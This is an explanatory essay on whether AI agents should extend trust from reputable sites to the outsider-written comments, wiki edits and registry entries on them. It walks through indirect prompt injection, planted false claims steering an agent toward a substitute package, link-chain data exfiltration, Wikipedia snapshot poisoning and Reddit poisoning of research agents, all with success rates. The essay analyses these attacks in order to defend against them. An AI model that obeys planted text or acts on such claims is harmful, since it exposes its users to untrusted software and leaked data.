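# Transitive trust when AI agents rely on reputable sources that outsiders can edit

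## What an agent reads, and who wrote it

Transitive trust is trust in one party that extends to a second because the first admits, lists or recommends it. Someone who relies on an encyclopedia also relies, usually without thinking about it, on editors they have never heard of, and a programmer who installs software from a well-known registry relies on whoever uploaded it. AI agents now do some of this reading and installing for people. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as web search, page fetching or a command line. Many of the manuals, wikis, forums and software registries that agents consult have good reputations but let outsiders add or change text, so an agent that trusts one of these sites may end up trusting text written by a stranger.

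### From a request to an action

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs tool calls, sets permissions and manages memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and model together. Researchers at United Nations University also distinguish the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers, command lines and databases in which the agent acts.

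Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a database library to a small web shop so that the shop can store its orders. The harness combines its standing instructions and the developer's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. InfoQ (2026) describes the next steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model returns a stream of reasoning and requests to use tools. The harness runs the requested tool, collects the result, appends the new material to the original prompt and sends it all back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message for the user. All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call, including both input and output. OpenAI warns that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window.

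For the web shop, the agent's first call is probably a search. A search tool typically returns a list of titles and addresses, often with a snippet, a short extract or description of each page. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gets only the titles and addresses, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. Either way, the agent has to choose a page based on very little information, much of it the name of the site. Here it picks the database project's official manual.

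The agent then fetches the page. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, describes a tool that puts the page's full text in the context window. An average web page takes up about 2,500 tokens and a large documentation page about 25,000. Claude Code's harness instead converts the page to Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks), cuts it off at a fixed length, and has a small, fast model answer a question about it. The main model usually receives only that answer, an arrangement that Anthropic calls "lossy by design". In that case, a detail such as who wrote a given paragraph reaches the main model only if the small model includes it in the answer.

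With the text in its context window, the agent adds a package to the shop's list of dependencies and runs the install command on the developer's machine.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The prompt now holds the harness's instructions, the developer's request, the model's own reasoning and a page from the open web, all in one sequence of tokens. To keep these apart, the harness wraps each part in role tags. A tag for tool output in effect marks the text inside as outside material that the model should use but not obey.

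Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well tags control which role a model assigns to text. They trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, the role it assigns to each token. The training data consisted of identical passages wrapped in different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then put real user messages inside tool-output tags. The classifiers gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of being a user's, although the probability should have been near zero if tags alone determined the role. In a separate test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the success rate rose from 2% where the planted command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. The classifier results come from four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters,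 and the researchers leave larger models to future work.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view of the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He compares language models with databases. A programmer can send a database a command and data separately, and the database will then never execute the data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf.

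### One address, four roles

The manual page in the example has two parts. The database's maintainers wrote the upper part, which explains how to connect to the database and names a client library that other developers made and most people use (the "usual package"). Below it is a comment section open to anyone who registers a free account, where a stranger has recommended a different package (the "substitute").

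Both texts sit at the same web address. Four roles are involved in each, and the address identifies only one of them.

| Role | The maintainers' text | The stranger's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Host: the site that publishes the text | The database project's manual | The database project's manual |
| Contributor: whoever wrote it | The maintainers | A visitor with a free account |
| Subject: whom or what the claim is about | Mainly the maintainers' own database | Two packages that other people make |
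| Reader: whoever takes it in and acts on it | The agent, on the developer's behalf | The agent, on the developer's behalf |

On many pages the host and the author are the same, because the host is writing about its own product. The distinction matters when other people can write there too, and current tools do little to preserve it. The fetch result that Anthropic documents contains the address, title, text and retrieval time, but no author field. Permissions apply to whole domains, so a developer who approves an online manual's domain also approves any comment section on it. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer before fetching a page, unless the page is on a built-in list of documentation sites or a domain the developer has permanently approved. For agents that handle sensitive data, Anthropic suggests restricting fetches to "known safe domains".

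Researchers have to inspect a page to find out who put a text on it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched a very large crawl of the web for instructions aimed at AI systems. They sorted the instructions they found by hand, according to whether they came from the site's operator, third parties such as job advertisers, or users. Only 1.8% came from users.

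Links raise the same problem. Until July 2026, Anthropic's fetch tool would open any address that appeared on a page it had already fetched, so permission to read one page extended to every page it linked to. Willison (2026), a software developer who logs such cases, describes how Ayush Paul exploited this rule. Paul built a site whose chains of links led Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links found in fetched pages. Paul owned the hostile site, but under the old rule the tool could also have followed a link that a stranger had added to someone else's site.

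### Two ways to misuse the comment

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads so that the agent will obey them. In the example, the stranger would write a comment ordering any AI system that processes the page to install the substitute at once. The attack works if the model treats the order as though it came from the developer or the harness.

The stranger could also give no orders and just write that the usual package has been abandoned and that most projects have moved to the substitute. If this is false, it is what *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) calls an attack by content, which means planting false or slanted statements, without any instructions, to change what an agent concludes. The task calls for a library that somebody still maintains. The false statement makes the substitute look like one, and switching to it would be good engineering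 if the statement were true.

Better role tags would not help against the false statement, because a model that perfectly recognised the comment as outside data, to use but not obey, would still use it. A filter for suspicious commands would also find nothing to remove, and Schlichtkrull notes that true and false claims generally look alike on the surface.

Evidence on newer models suggests that the gap in difficulty between the two attacks is growing. In August 2026 Willison reported on a test that Anthropic had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. Across 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automatic classifier approves or blocks most actions. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still advises developers to run agents where they cannot reach anything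 valuable. Even so, a success rate of zero is far below the 70% that Ye and colleagues recorded for the most convincing planted commands.

The published figures for attacks by content are older and worse. Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios, on subjects from charity appeals to useless products, in which a search returned a misleading document and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Nineteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, included it in 62% to 98% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 did best. Its successor, Sonnet 5, was not tested, and including a document in a summary is a smaller step than installing software because of it. The rates also cover only misleading documents, so they may partly reflect a general readiness to include whatever a search returns. Information about the source mattered a great deal. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 90% to 25% when the prompt included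 a critical note about the source.

The two attacks are hard to tell apart in technical documentation, because a manual consists largely of instructions that the reader is supposed to follow. An agent that ignored every "run this command" could not install anything. Willison gives the example of a package whose setup notes include a step to run a malicious helper program before the tests. The notes look like ordinary setup advice to a model, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could catch the attack.

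### How a human would read the same page

A developer who opened the manual in a browser would see the comment in its own box, under a heading, with a username and perhaps a date from nine years ago. An agent may receive only some of this. The fetch tool of OpenClaw, another agent, extracts what it identifies as the main content and returns it as Markdown or plain text. Such a step might remove the comments entirely or keep them without the box.

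Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to follow planted instructions when a page loses its layout. They took 100 such instructions from real pages and asked 13 models to summarise each page in several formats. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, against 1.1% on the original HTML and 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The HTML figure makes the models look more resistant than they are, because about a fifth of those runs failed when the page was too long for the context window. Only 3.5% of the snapshot runs failed, so comparing plain text with snapshots is fairer, and the result suggests that the missing layout cues explain the difference. However, most of the planted text was hidden from human view, and the researchers did not test whether a model discounts a visible comment more when it can tell that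 it is a comment.

An agent also reads far more pages than a person would. Claude Code allows 200 search calls per session by default, and each call can run up to eight searches. Nobody checks that many sources manually, and the developer delegated the task to avoid doing so.

The agent also acts with its user's permissions. A person who believes a bad comment may reconsider before typing the install command, but an agent with a command line can go from reading to installing within seconds. Asking the developer to approve each step offers limited protection. In an Anthropic study that Willison summarises, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands.

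David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A similar idea underlies integrity labels, which are marks on data that limit how far its source may influence an agent's actions. For the manual page, the result depends on whether the party is the host or the stranger who wrote the comment. If it is the host, the agent may install what the page recommends, since the developer would trust the database's maintainers on how to connect to their own database. If it is the stranger, the agent may do almost nothing based on the comment, and it will also ignore the many comments in which outsiders correct a real mistake in a manual. The maintainers did not write the comment, but they run the site it appears on and may or may not have read it. The rule leaves open how much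 more an agent should trust the comment because of the host's reputation.

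## Whether trust passes from a site to its contributors

How much the comment's location should increase an agent's trust in it depends on what the developer trusts the database's maintainers to do. In this sense of trust, A trusts B for a particular task X. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, calls X the scope of the trust, and scopes can be narrow. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, borrows examples from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who would trust one person to repay $10 but not $10,000, and another to repay $10,000 but not to babysit. The developer trusts the maintainers to explain how to connect to their own database, but they may not be good judges of other people's packages or of the people who comment on their manual.

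### Doing a job and recommending someone for it

Jøsang distinguishes functional trust, or trust in someone to do a thing, from referral trust, or trust in someone to recommend others who do it. In Jøsang's example, Alice needs her car serviced and asks Bob, who sends her to a mechanic named Eric. Alice has referral trust in Bob, and Bob has functional trust in Eric, so Alice gains indirect functional trust in Eric even though she has never seen his work.

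Longer chains work the same way if every link except the last is referral trust and the task at the last link falls within the scope of all the earlier ones. In another of Jøsang's examples, Bob is Alice's babysitter and Eric is Bob's mechanic. Alice's confidence in Bob as a babysitter gives her no reason to trust Eric with either her child or her car.

In the upper part of the manual page, the maintainers themselves name the usual package, so a developer who thinks the maintainers know which libraries work with their database can trust the package on their word. To trust the substitute on the maintainers' word as well, the developer would need them to vouch for the stranger who recommends it. But the maintainers have never recommended this stranger, and they do not choose who comments, since anyone with a free account can.

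### Trust and exposure

Security writers disagree about whether trust is transitive, partly because they use "trust" to mean different things. *Transitive Trust*, a Columbia University lecture slide, states without conditions that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it. Christianson and Harbison (1997) reject that rule in *Why isn't trust transitive?*. They object to any account of trust in which B can add to the things A trusts without A's consent or even knowledge, because A then cannot limit trust to the parties A chose. They also argue that people often confuse trust with other notions that are transitive.

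Harbison (1997), in *Trusting in Computer Systems*, identifies one of these notions as reliance. A relies on B if A needs B's contribution to complete some activity. If B relies on C for that contribution, A also relies on C, whether or not A knows or agrees. Harbison suspects that people mean reliance when they call trust transitive. On that reading, the slide is right about exposure, because an agent that acts on the comment exposes the web shop to the stranger even if nobody decided to trust the stranger, but this exposure gives the agent no reason to believe what the stranger wrote.

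Christianson later examined an attempted proof that trust is transitive to find the step that fails. Suppose Alice knows that Bob trusts Carol on some subject and considers Bob a competent judge of it. Carol tells Alice something. Alice reasons that Bob would believe it if he knew what Carol had told her, and that Bob's beliefs on the subject are sound, so it must be true. The argument would work equally well if Bob were a liar, which Christianson takes as a sign that it is flawed. Alice wrongly assumes she can tell from Carol's message to her what Bob would understand Carol to be saying to him.

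In Christianson's counterexample, Carol keeps a backup of Bob's secret key and is about to lose power. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of characters. Bob knows this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice forms a false belief about the key, even though she trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol, and Bob has told her nothing.

Bob might recommend his mechanic to Alice because he has always had excellent service, but the mechanic treats him well because she wants to date him. Bob's trust is justified and his recommendation is honest, yet Alice gets worse service. Likewise, the maintainers of a manual may have good reason to listen to a regular commenter because they know the person's habits or test each suggestion before using it, but an agent that reads the same comment has neither protection.

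Writers who accept that trust can pass from one party to another attach conditions. In *Trust Transfer in Distributed Systems*, Dong, Russello and Dulay observe that trust is not always transferable and look for the conditions under which it is. Downes's notes on a talk by Dong, *Trust Models* (2007), include two of these conditions. For A to trust C through B, A must trust B as a recommender, and the trust must serve a common purpose throughout. Jøsang adds that B must tell A about C.

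The person at the end of a trust path should also be able to see the path. If Bob passes on advice from Claire, Jøsang thinks Alice should receive Claire's recommendation unaltered instead of an opinion Bob derived from it. Jøsang also wants people to recommend only from first-hand experience, so that opinions do not travel in loops. The comment on the manual page meets these conditions poorly. The maintainers' expertise covers their own database, they have not recommended the stranger who wrote the comment, and the model cannot see who wrote it if the harness drops the username before passing on the text.

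### The missing premise

An agent that trusts the comment because it trusts the manual is in effect arguing as follows:

1. The host is reliable.
2. This text is on the host.
3. Therefore this text is reliable.

Trust in a site extends to a text on it only if the people who run the site vouch for that text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) bases a defence on almost the same test. It treats content as untrusted if the page's owner "cannot vouch for it", whoever wrote it, so a user's review and a listing that the owner copied from another company both count as untrusted. The defence replaces this content with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page.

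The researchers argue that site owners know which parts of their pages hold contributors' material and could mark those parts with little effort. When the researchers labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand, 15 to 30 patterns per site covered every untrusted region. They tested the defence with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all of which now have successors, and none of the instructions they planted succeeded.

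When a task requires the hidden text, the agent sends a question to a second model, which reads the text and may return only a number, a date, a true-or-false value or a choice from a fixed list. These limits keep a planted command from reaching the agent, but the answer can still be false. If the question is whether the usual package has been abandoned, the second model may read the stranger's comment and return "true". Nikolić and colleagues themselves assume that an attacker whose text enters a model's context window can control that model's output.

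How far trust in a site should extend to the text on it depends on the kind of text. It is most justified for a newspaper article, because an editor decides to publish it and the paper answers for mistakes with corrections and sometimes in court. But the paper does not vouch for every statement by the people it quotes, or for the advertisements and reader comments on the same page.

On many wikis an edit appears as soon as its writer saves it, before anyone else has read it. A wiki earns its reputation because other editors tend to find and fix errors over time, so that reputation reflects an average over many pages and long periods. A paragraph that someone changed five minutes ago has not yet been through that process.

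A comment under a manual gets less review than the manual itself. A moderator may have removed spam and abuse, but the remaining comments may never have been checked for accuracy.

The operators of a package registry typically vouch only that the file being downloaded is the one a particular account uploaded under that name. They do not promise that the code is safe or that the uploader described it accurately. An agent that reads the description as a statement by the registry has mistaken an assurance about the file's origin for one about its quality.

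Language models respond to the name attached to a text. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. They attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much these labels shifted the probability of each answer. Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All of them also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

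The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, had up to 72 billion parameters, and are much less capable than those in current agents. Each table carried only one source name, so the experiment does not show how a model treats a private person's comment on an institution's site. The results do suggest that the choice of label matters. If a harness labels the comment with only the page's address, the model receives it under the institution's name.

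### Discounting a recommendation

Subjective logic, a form of probability theory that Jøsang developed, can be used to calculate how much trust a recommendation passes on. An opinion about a claim consists of three numbers, belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) explains how these numbers relate to evidence. With *p* observations in favour and *n* against, belief is *p*/(*p* + *n* + 2), disbelief is *n*/(*p* + *n* + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(*p* + *n* + 2). Seven observations in favour and one against give 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, while having no observations gives an uncertainty of 1.

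Suppose Alice has an opinion of Bob as a recommender, and Bob has an opinion of a claim. The standard discounting rule, in the version that Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, call the safe and conservative one, gives Alice's opinion of the claim:

- Belief = Alice's belief in Bob × Bob's belief in the claim
- Disbelief = Alice's belief in Bob × Bob's disbelief in the claim
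- Uncertainty = Alice's disbelief in Bob + Alice's uncertainty about Bob + (Alice's belief in Bob × Bob's uncertainty about the claim)

If 36 of Bob's past recommendations turned out well and two turned out badly, Alice's belief in him is 0.9. If Bob's belief in a claim is 0.7, Alice's is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's, of Bob as a recommender | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
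| Bob's, of the claim | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Alice's, of the claim | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Alice's doubts about Bob make her uncertain about the claim, because a recommendation from someone she disbelieves gives her no evidence for or against it. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) includes this rule among current methods.

For the manual page, the maintainers take Bob's place. If they have never read the comment, their opinion of it is 0 belief, 0 disbelief and 1 uncertainty. The rule then gives the agent the same opinion, however much it trusts the maintainers, because their reputation can only add weight to a recommendation and they have made none.

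One could argue that comments on a good site deserve some trust because most commenters there are honest. Jøsang and colleagues describe a similar case in which a stranger arrives in a town known for its honest citizens and asks the first passer-by for a mechanic. The standard rule leaves the stranger completely uncertain, which seems too strict. An alternative rule uses the base rate, which is the probability that a person is reliable before there is any evidence about that person in particular. If the base rate is 0.99 and the passer-by is completely sure, the stranger's belief in the mechanic is 0.99. The researchers find it odd to hold such a firm belief without any evidence about the passer-by, and they suggest using this rule only for the last link in a chain.

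The base rate of honesty among commenters is also a poor guide when somebody is trying to deceive agents. It applies to a commenter picked at random, but an attacker can post under the pages that agents are most likely to consult for a particular task. Even if 99% of a site's commenters are honest, the other 1% may have written the only comment about the package that an agent is looking up.

Another fault of the discounting rule is that its result depends on how a source divides up its evidence. Škorić and colleagues trace this to the rule multiplying opinions instead of the evidence behind them. Suppose Bob has made 16 observations, all in favour of a claim, and Alice's belief in him is again 0.9. If he reports them all at once, her belief in the claim is 0.80. If he reports them one at a time and she discounts each report before combining them, it is 0.87. A contributor could exploit this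 by spreading one point over several comments. Škorić and colleagues propose discounting the amount of evidence instead, which gives the same result however Bob divides up his reports.

### Long chains and weak links

Trust decreases with each link in a chain. If each of ten links is trusted at 0.98, trust across the whole chain is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82. Software packages that depend on other packages form such chains, as do the certificates behind secure websites. Some designs discount trust more steeply. *NostrAgent* (2026), a proposed identity system for AI agents, halves the score at every link and follows chains for at most four links, so four fully trusted links yield a score of only about 0.06.

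Multiplication assumes that the links fail independently. For a single chain, this assumption does not matter much. The whole chain holds 98% of the time if one cause, such as a shared login service, would break all ten links at once, and 80% of the time if no two links ever fail together. The error grows when an agent treats several chains as confirming one another. Two chains of this length would both fail about 3% of the time if they were independent, but 18% of the time if they always failed together.

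Jøsang and colleagues show how counting the same recommendation more than once can produce false confidence. In their example, one person passes an opinion with a belief of 0.7 to six others, who also repeat it to one another. The last of them treats every route as independent and arrives at a belief of 0.76, which is higher than the first person's. Counting the original recommendation once would have given 0.49.

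The calculation is also unreliable when there is an attacker, because 0.98 describes how often a link holds in ordinary use, while an attacker looks for the link that is easiest to break. According to the Columbia slide, a network of trust is only as secure as its weakest link. Suppose a chain has nine links that each hold 99.9% of the time, followed by a comment section in which 98% of past comments were accurate. The product is still 0.97, but someone who wants to plant a false statement can ignore the first nine links, because the comment section accepts whatever a registered user types.

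### How much trust an agent can inherit

An agent that refused all inherited trust could hardly do anything. It could not install an operating system update or look up a function in a manual, because it cannot verify most of what these contain. Christianson accepts that trust is unavoidable online, because someone who makes no trust assumptions cannot complete a transaction. Philosophers of testimony, who study how people learn from one another's words, similarly point out that nobody can personally confirm more than a small part of what they know about history, medicine or distant countries. Christianson cites John Hardwig, who wrote about trust in science and mathematics, for the principle that if Alice knows that Bob knows something, then Alice knows it too.

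This is a strong reply, but it does not justify extending trust from the host to the comment. Hardwig's principle requires Bob to know the thing in question, and the maintainers may not even know that the comment exists. The testimony comes from a stranger, so the reply would apply only if agents should believe strangers until they prove unreliable. Christianson considers that policy unsafe online, because someone whom Alice has caught cheating can return under another name, and Alice cannot tell that it is the same person.

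One can also rely on people without having to trust them. In one of Christianson's examples, Bob issues a security certificate for Alice's software after Carol has run the required tests. Alice relies on both of them, but the tests are public, so if she has the skill she can run them herself and find out whether Bob acted correctly. Agents are often in the same position. They cannot check everything they read, but they can check the few claims on which a risky action depends. For example, when the stranger says that the usual package has been abandoned, the agent can take a few seconds to look for recent releases on the package's own page.

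How much checking is worthwhile depends on what could go wrong. Jøsang distinguishes reliability trust, an estimate of how likely something is to perform, from decision trust, a willingness to depend on it in a given situation. People would refuse to climb down a worn rope from a third-floor window in a fire drill, but in a real fire they would use it because the alternative is worse, even though their estimate of its strength is the same. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) draws a related distinction for agents between reputation, a public record of reliability, and trust, a private threshold that depends on the task. An agent with an excellent reputation may therefore still fall short when the stakes are high.

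A similar limit applies to permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) accepts that one agent may safely pass authority to another, but finds that agents often do so without explicitly narrowing it. An agent whose subtask is to summarise a document should not inherit permission to edit it, and permission to read a page should not become permission to submit a form. An agent can limit its reliance on a host's reputation in the same way. It can rely only on what the operators actually assure about the kind of text it is reading, only for the purpose they intend, and only for actions whose failure the user could tolerate.

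The comment on the manual page comes with almost no such assurance, but the agent can still treat it as a lead. It can check the usual package's own pages to see whether anyone still maintains the package, then report back to the developer before changing the shop's dependencies.

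## Comments, wikis and documentation that outsiders can edit

On the database manual's page, an outsider can add a comment but cannot change the maintainers' text. Other sites give outsiders more or less freedom. How much a reader should worry about write access, the ability to put text on a site, depends on what an outsider may do there, who reviews the result and when, and how long the text stays up.

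### Kinds of write access

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) separates open-edit platforms such as Wikipedia, where visitors can rewrite existing text, from append-only platforms such as Reddit, where visitors can only add posts or replies. Some other services, including package registries and Context7, give each outsider their own entry to fill in. Context7 supplies coding agents with documentation for software libraries.

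| Source | What an outsider may do | Who reviews it | What ends its stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Change the text of most pages | Other editors, usually after it appears | An editor reverts it |
| Reddit | Add posts and comments | Volunteer moderators and automatic filters, mostly afterwards | The author or a moderator deletes it |
| PHP manual (official guide to a programming language) | Add a note below the official text | Volunteer editors, helped by readers' votes | An editor deletes it |
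| Stack Overflow (questions and answers for programmers) | Post answers and suggest edits to other people's | Voters judge answers afterwards; experienced users approve suggested edits first | The author, moderators or senior users delete it |
| Company wiki | Change most pages, for anyone with a staff login | Often nobody | A colleague notices |
| Context7 | Register a library and write its entry | Screening software, before the service stores it | The service or the library's owner removes it |

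On an open-edit page, a false sentence can appear in a paragraph that careful people wrote, and a reader has to open the page's history to see who added it. An append-only site shows a username next to each contribution, although an agent's harness may drop the username. On a site where people fill in their own entries, each person writes everything in their entry, including the description and instructions for use, but cannot change anyone else's.

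The public cannot reach a company wiki, but the people who can edit it may have far less authority than the agent that reads it. Srivastava (2026), in *Your Agent Trusts That Wiki. Should It?*, describes building an agent that repaired a company's servers at night by following a runbook, a wiki page of repair steps. The agent had permission to delete and rebuild parts of the system. The security team asked what would happen if someone changed the page. An added line telling the agent to rebuild a component whenever memory ran low would look like any other step.

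Srivastava proposes that the agent work from an approved version of the page and refuse risky actions if the text has changed since approval. In Srivastava's own small benchmark, a filter for suspicious content caught 14 of 40 harmful changes. Checks on the integrity of the page caught 37, but also blocked 4 of 60 legitimate runs. A strict comparison with the approved text should catch every change, so the three misses suggest that the checks in the benchmark were looser than that.

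### How long a false text survives

Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, which makes it the easiest of these sources to measure. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how long editors took to undo changes to the English edition over the 18 months up to June 2022. Editors undid about half of the reverted edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. About 32% of them lasted more than an hour.

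The researchers wanted to know whether a short-lived edit could still do lasting damage. At the time, developers of language models usually trained on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia produced on the 1st and 20th of each month, rather than on the live site. The snapshot software worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace over nearly a day, so anyone could predict when it would reach an article from when it had done so in the previous snapshot. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore edit an article shortly before its turn, and the snapshot would keep the false text even if an editor removed it from the live page minutes later.

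Carlini and colleagues estimated that this method could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and noted that limits on editing speed and account bans would probably keep a real attacker below that figure. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier targets than the English one, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. They suggested saving the articles for each snapshot in random order, or holding the snapshot back for a day so that it could include trusted editors' corrections.

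The attack targeted training data. An agent that fetches the live article gets a correction as soon as an editor makes it. However, agents also read copies, including the extracts that search engines show with their results. Zhang and colleagues point out that a search index lags behind the pages it covers, so a search could still return a sentence that an editor has already deleted.

The timings also cover only edits that somebody undid, so they leave out the worst cases. Between 2012 and 2022, an editor using the name Zhemao wrote more than 200 linked articles on the Chinese Wikipedia about invented episodes in medieval Russian history. She claimed a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to support her own edits. Another editor gave her an award. One of her articles, on Soviet deportations, passed the site's review for featured articles and later appeared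 in the English, Arabic and Russian editions.

Other editors had checked that Zhemao's articles cited sources and were not copied, but not whether the obscure books she cited supported what she wrote. Some of those books did not exist. The hoax ended when Yifan, a novelist researching a book, became curious about a silver mine in the town of Kashin. He noticed that the Russian edition had much shorter articles on these subjects or none at all, and Russian speakers helped him check the references. A system that scores wiki authors by how long their text survives would have rated Zhemao highly.

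Her success suggests that how long a false text survives depends less on the site's rules than on whether any reader can notice the mistake and cares enough to check it. Popular articles have many such readers. A two-sentence article about a made-up Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens, which cited nothing, lasted almost ten years on the English Wikipedia because few people had reason to look at it. Technical questions often lead agents to similarly little-read pages, such as a note about one option of one function.

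### One comment in many reports

A planted comment affects agents only if they find it. Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens with deep-research agents, which split a user's question into many web searches and write a report with citations. An attacker cannot know which searches the agent will run. This might protect the user, because a single bad page could get lost among dozens of results.

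The researchers asked three openly available agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions. All three agents used Google results and wrote with GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. The questions fell into 11 clusters, each about one topic, such as cancelling an internet contract, finding brunch in Detroit or choosing antivirus software. Most questions within a cluster were rewordings of one another.

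For each page, the researchers calculated its recurrence, which is the share of a cluster's questions for which the agent retrieved that page:

Recurrence of a page = questions for which the agent retrieved it ÷ questions in the cluster

User-generated content, meaning text written by a site's users, made up 17% to 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved, and Reddit supplied more than half of it. When OmniThink worked on a cluster of 11 versions of a question about two vacuum cleaners, one YouTube video came up for all 11, which is a recurrence of 1. For every agent, at least 10 of the 11 clusters contained a user-written page that came up for two or more questions. An attacker can look for such pages by typing likely questions into a search engine.

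To test an attack without touching the real web, the researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent. Whenever a result came from the chosen page, they added a sentence of about 13 words recommending a product, service or business that did not exist. They then counted how often the agent received the sentence, which they call exposure, and how often the finished report named the invented thing, which they call a mention. No report mentioned it without exposure, so the overall rate is the product of two others:

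Mention rate = exposure rate × mention rate among exposed runs

For Co-STORM, with one altered page per cluster, this gives 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-generated share of retrieved addresses | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| Runs in which the agent received the sentence | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Mentions, as a share of those runs | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
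| Mentions, as a share of all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of generated reports named the invented thing, but in the detailed results those figures apply only to runs in which the agent had received the sentence. Across all runs, the share was between a fifth and just over a third.

When the researchers altered every result from one Reddit community instead of a single page, STORM's exposure to the planted sentence rose to 90.3% and its overall mention rate to 51.4%. OmniThink's exposure also rose, to 86.4%, but its overall mention rate fell to 20.0% because it used the sentence less often when it received it. OmniThink gives the model that writes each report section only the passages most similar to the section's topic, which seems to filter out some planted text. Co-STORM has no such filter and adds every search extract to its store of findings.

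The subject also mattered. Among exposed runs, the agents mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company 45% to 100% of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues guess that the model is less likely to accept claims about an unknown coin. Each rate comes from a small number of runs.

In one test, the planted sentence praised an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin. Co-STORM's report called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread. In a similar test, OmniThink wrote that locals consistently highlighted the restaurant, but it attributed this to the websites of two real restaurants, so a reader who checked the citations would not have found the single comment behind the claim.

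A 13-word sentence makes up a large part of a search extract, so the researchers also gave the agents complete Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, yet 30% to 53% of exposed runs produced a mention. For every agent, this rate was 9 to 12 percentage points lower than in the test that altered three search extracts, so longer pages helped somewhat. The researchers conclude that dilution made little difference, but they compare the full-thread test, which altered three pages per cluster, with the single-page test.

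### Supplements, commercial products and limits

After news coverage of an early draft of Zhang and colleagues' paper, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements reported that people were already planting comments there to influence AI answers, and changed their moderation. The researchers then collected 460 questions from such communities, mostly about compounds with little evidence behind them, and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that does not exist. The agent received the planted text for 99 questions and mentioned the compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the total. It received the text much less often than in the main test because the questions were more varied and led to fewer of the same pages. When it did receive the text, it mentioned the compound in 46.5% of cases, almost as often as in the main test.

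Attacking commercial products would have required posting false claims on the real web, which the researchers considered unethical, so they only counted citations. User-generated content made up 623 of 5,157 citations (12.1%) from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 3 of 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI's Deep Research. These were 2025 versions of the products, and both companies have since released newer models.

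The gap shows that a research agent can produce cited reports while citing almost no such content. It is less clear whether OpenAI's product is also harder to poison. The product may retrieve few user-written pages, or it may read them and cite something else, and a page can influence a report without being cited.

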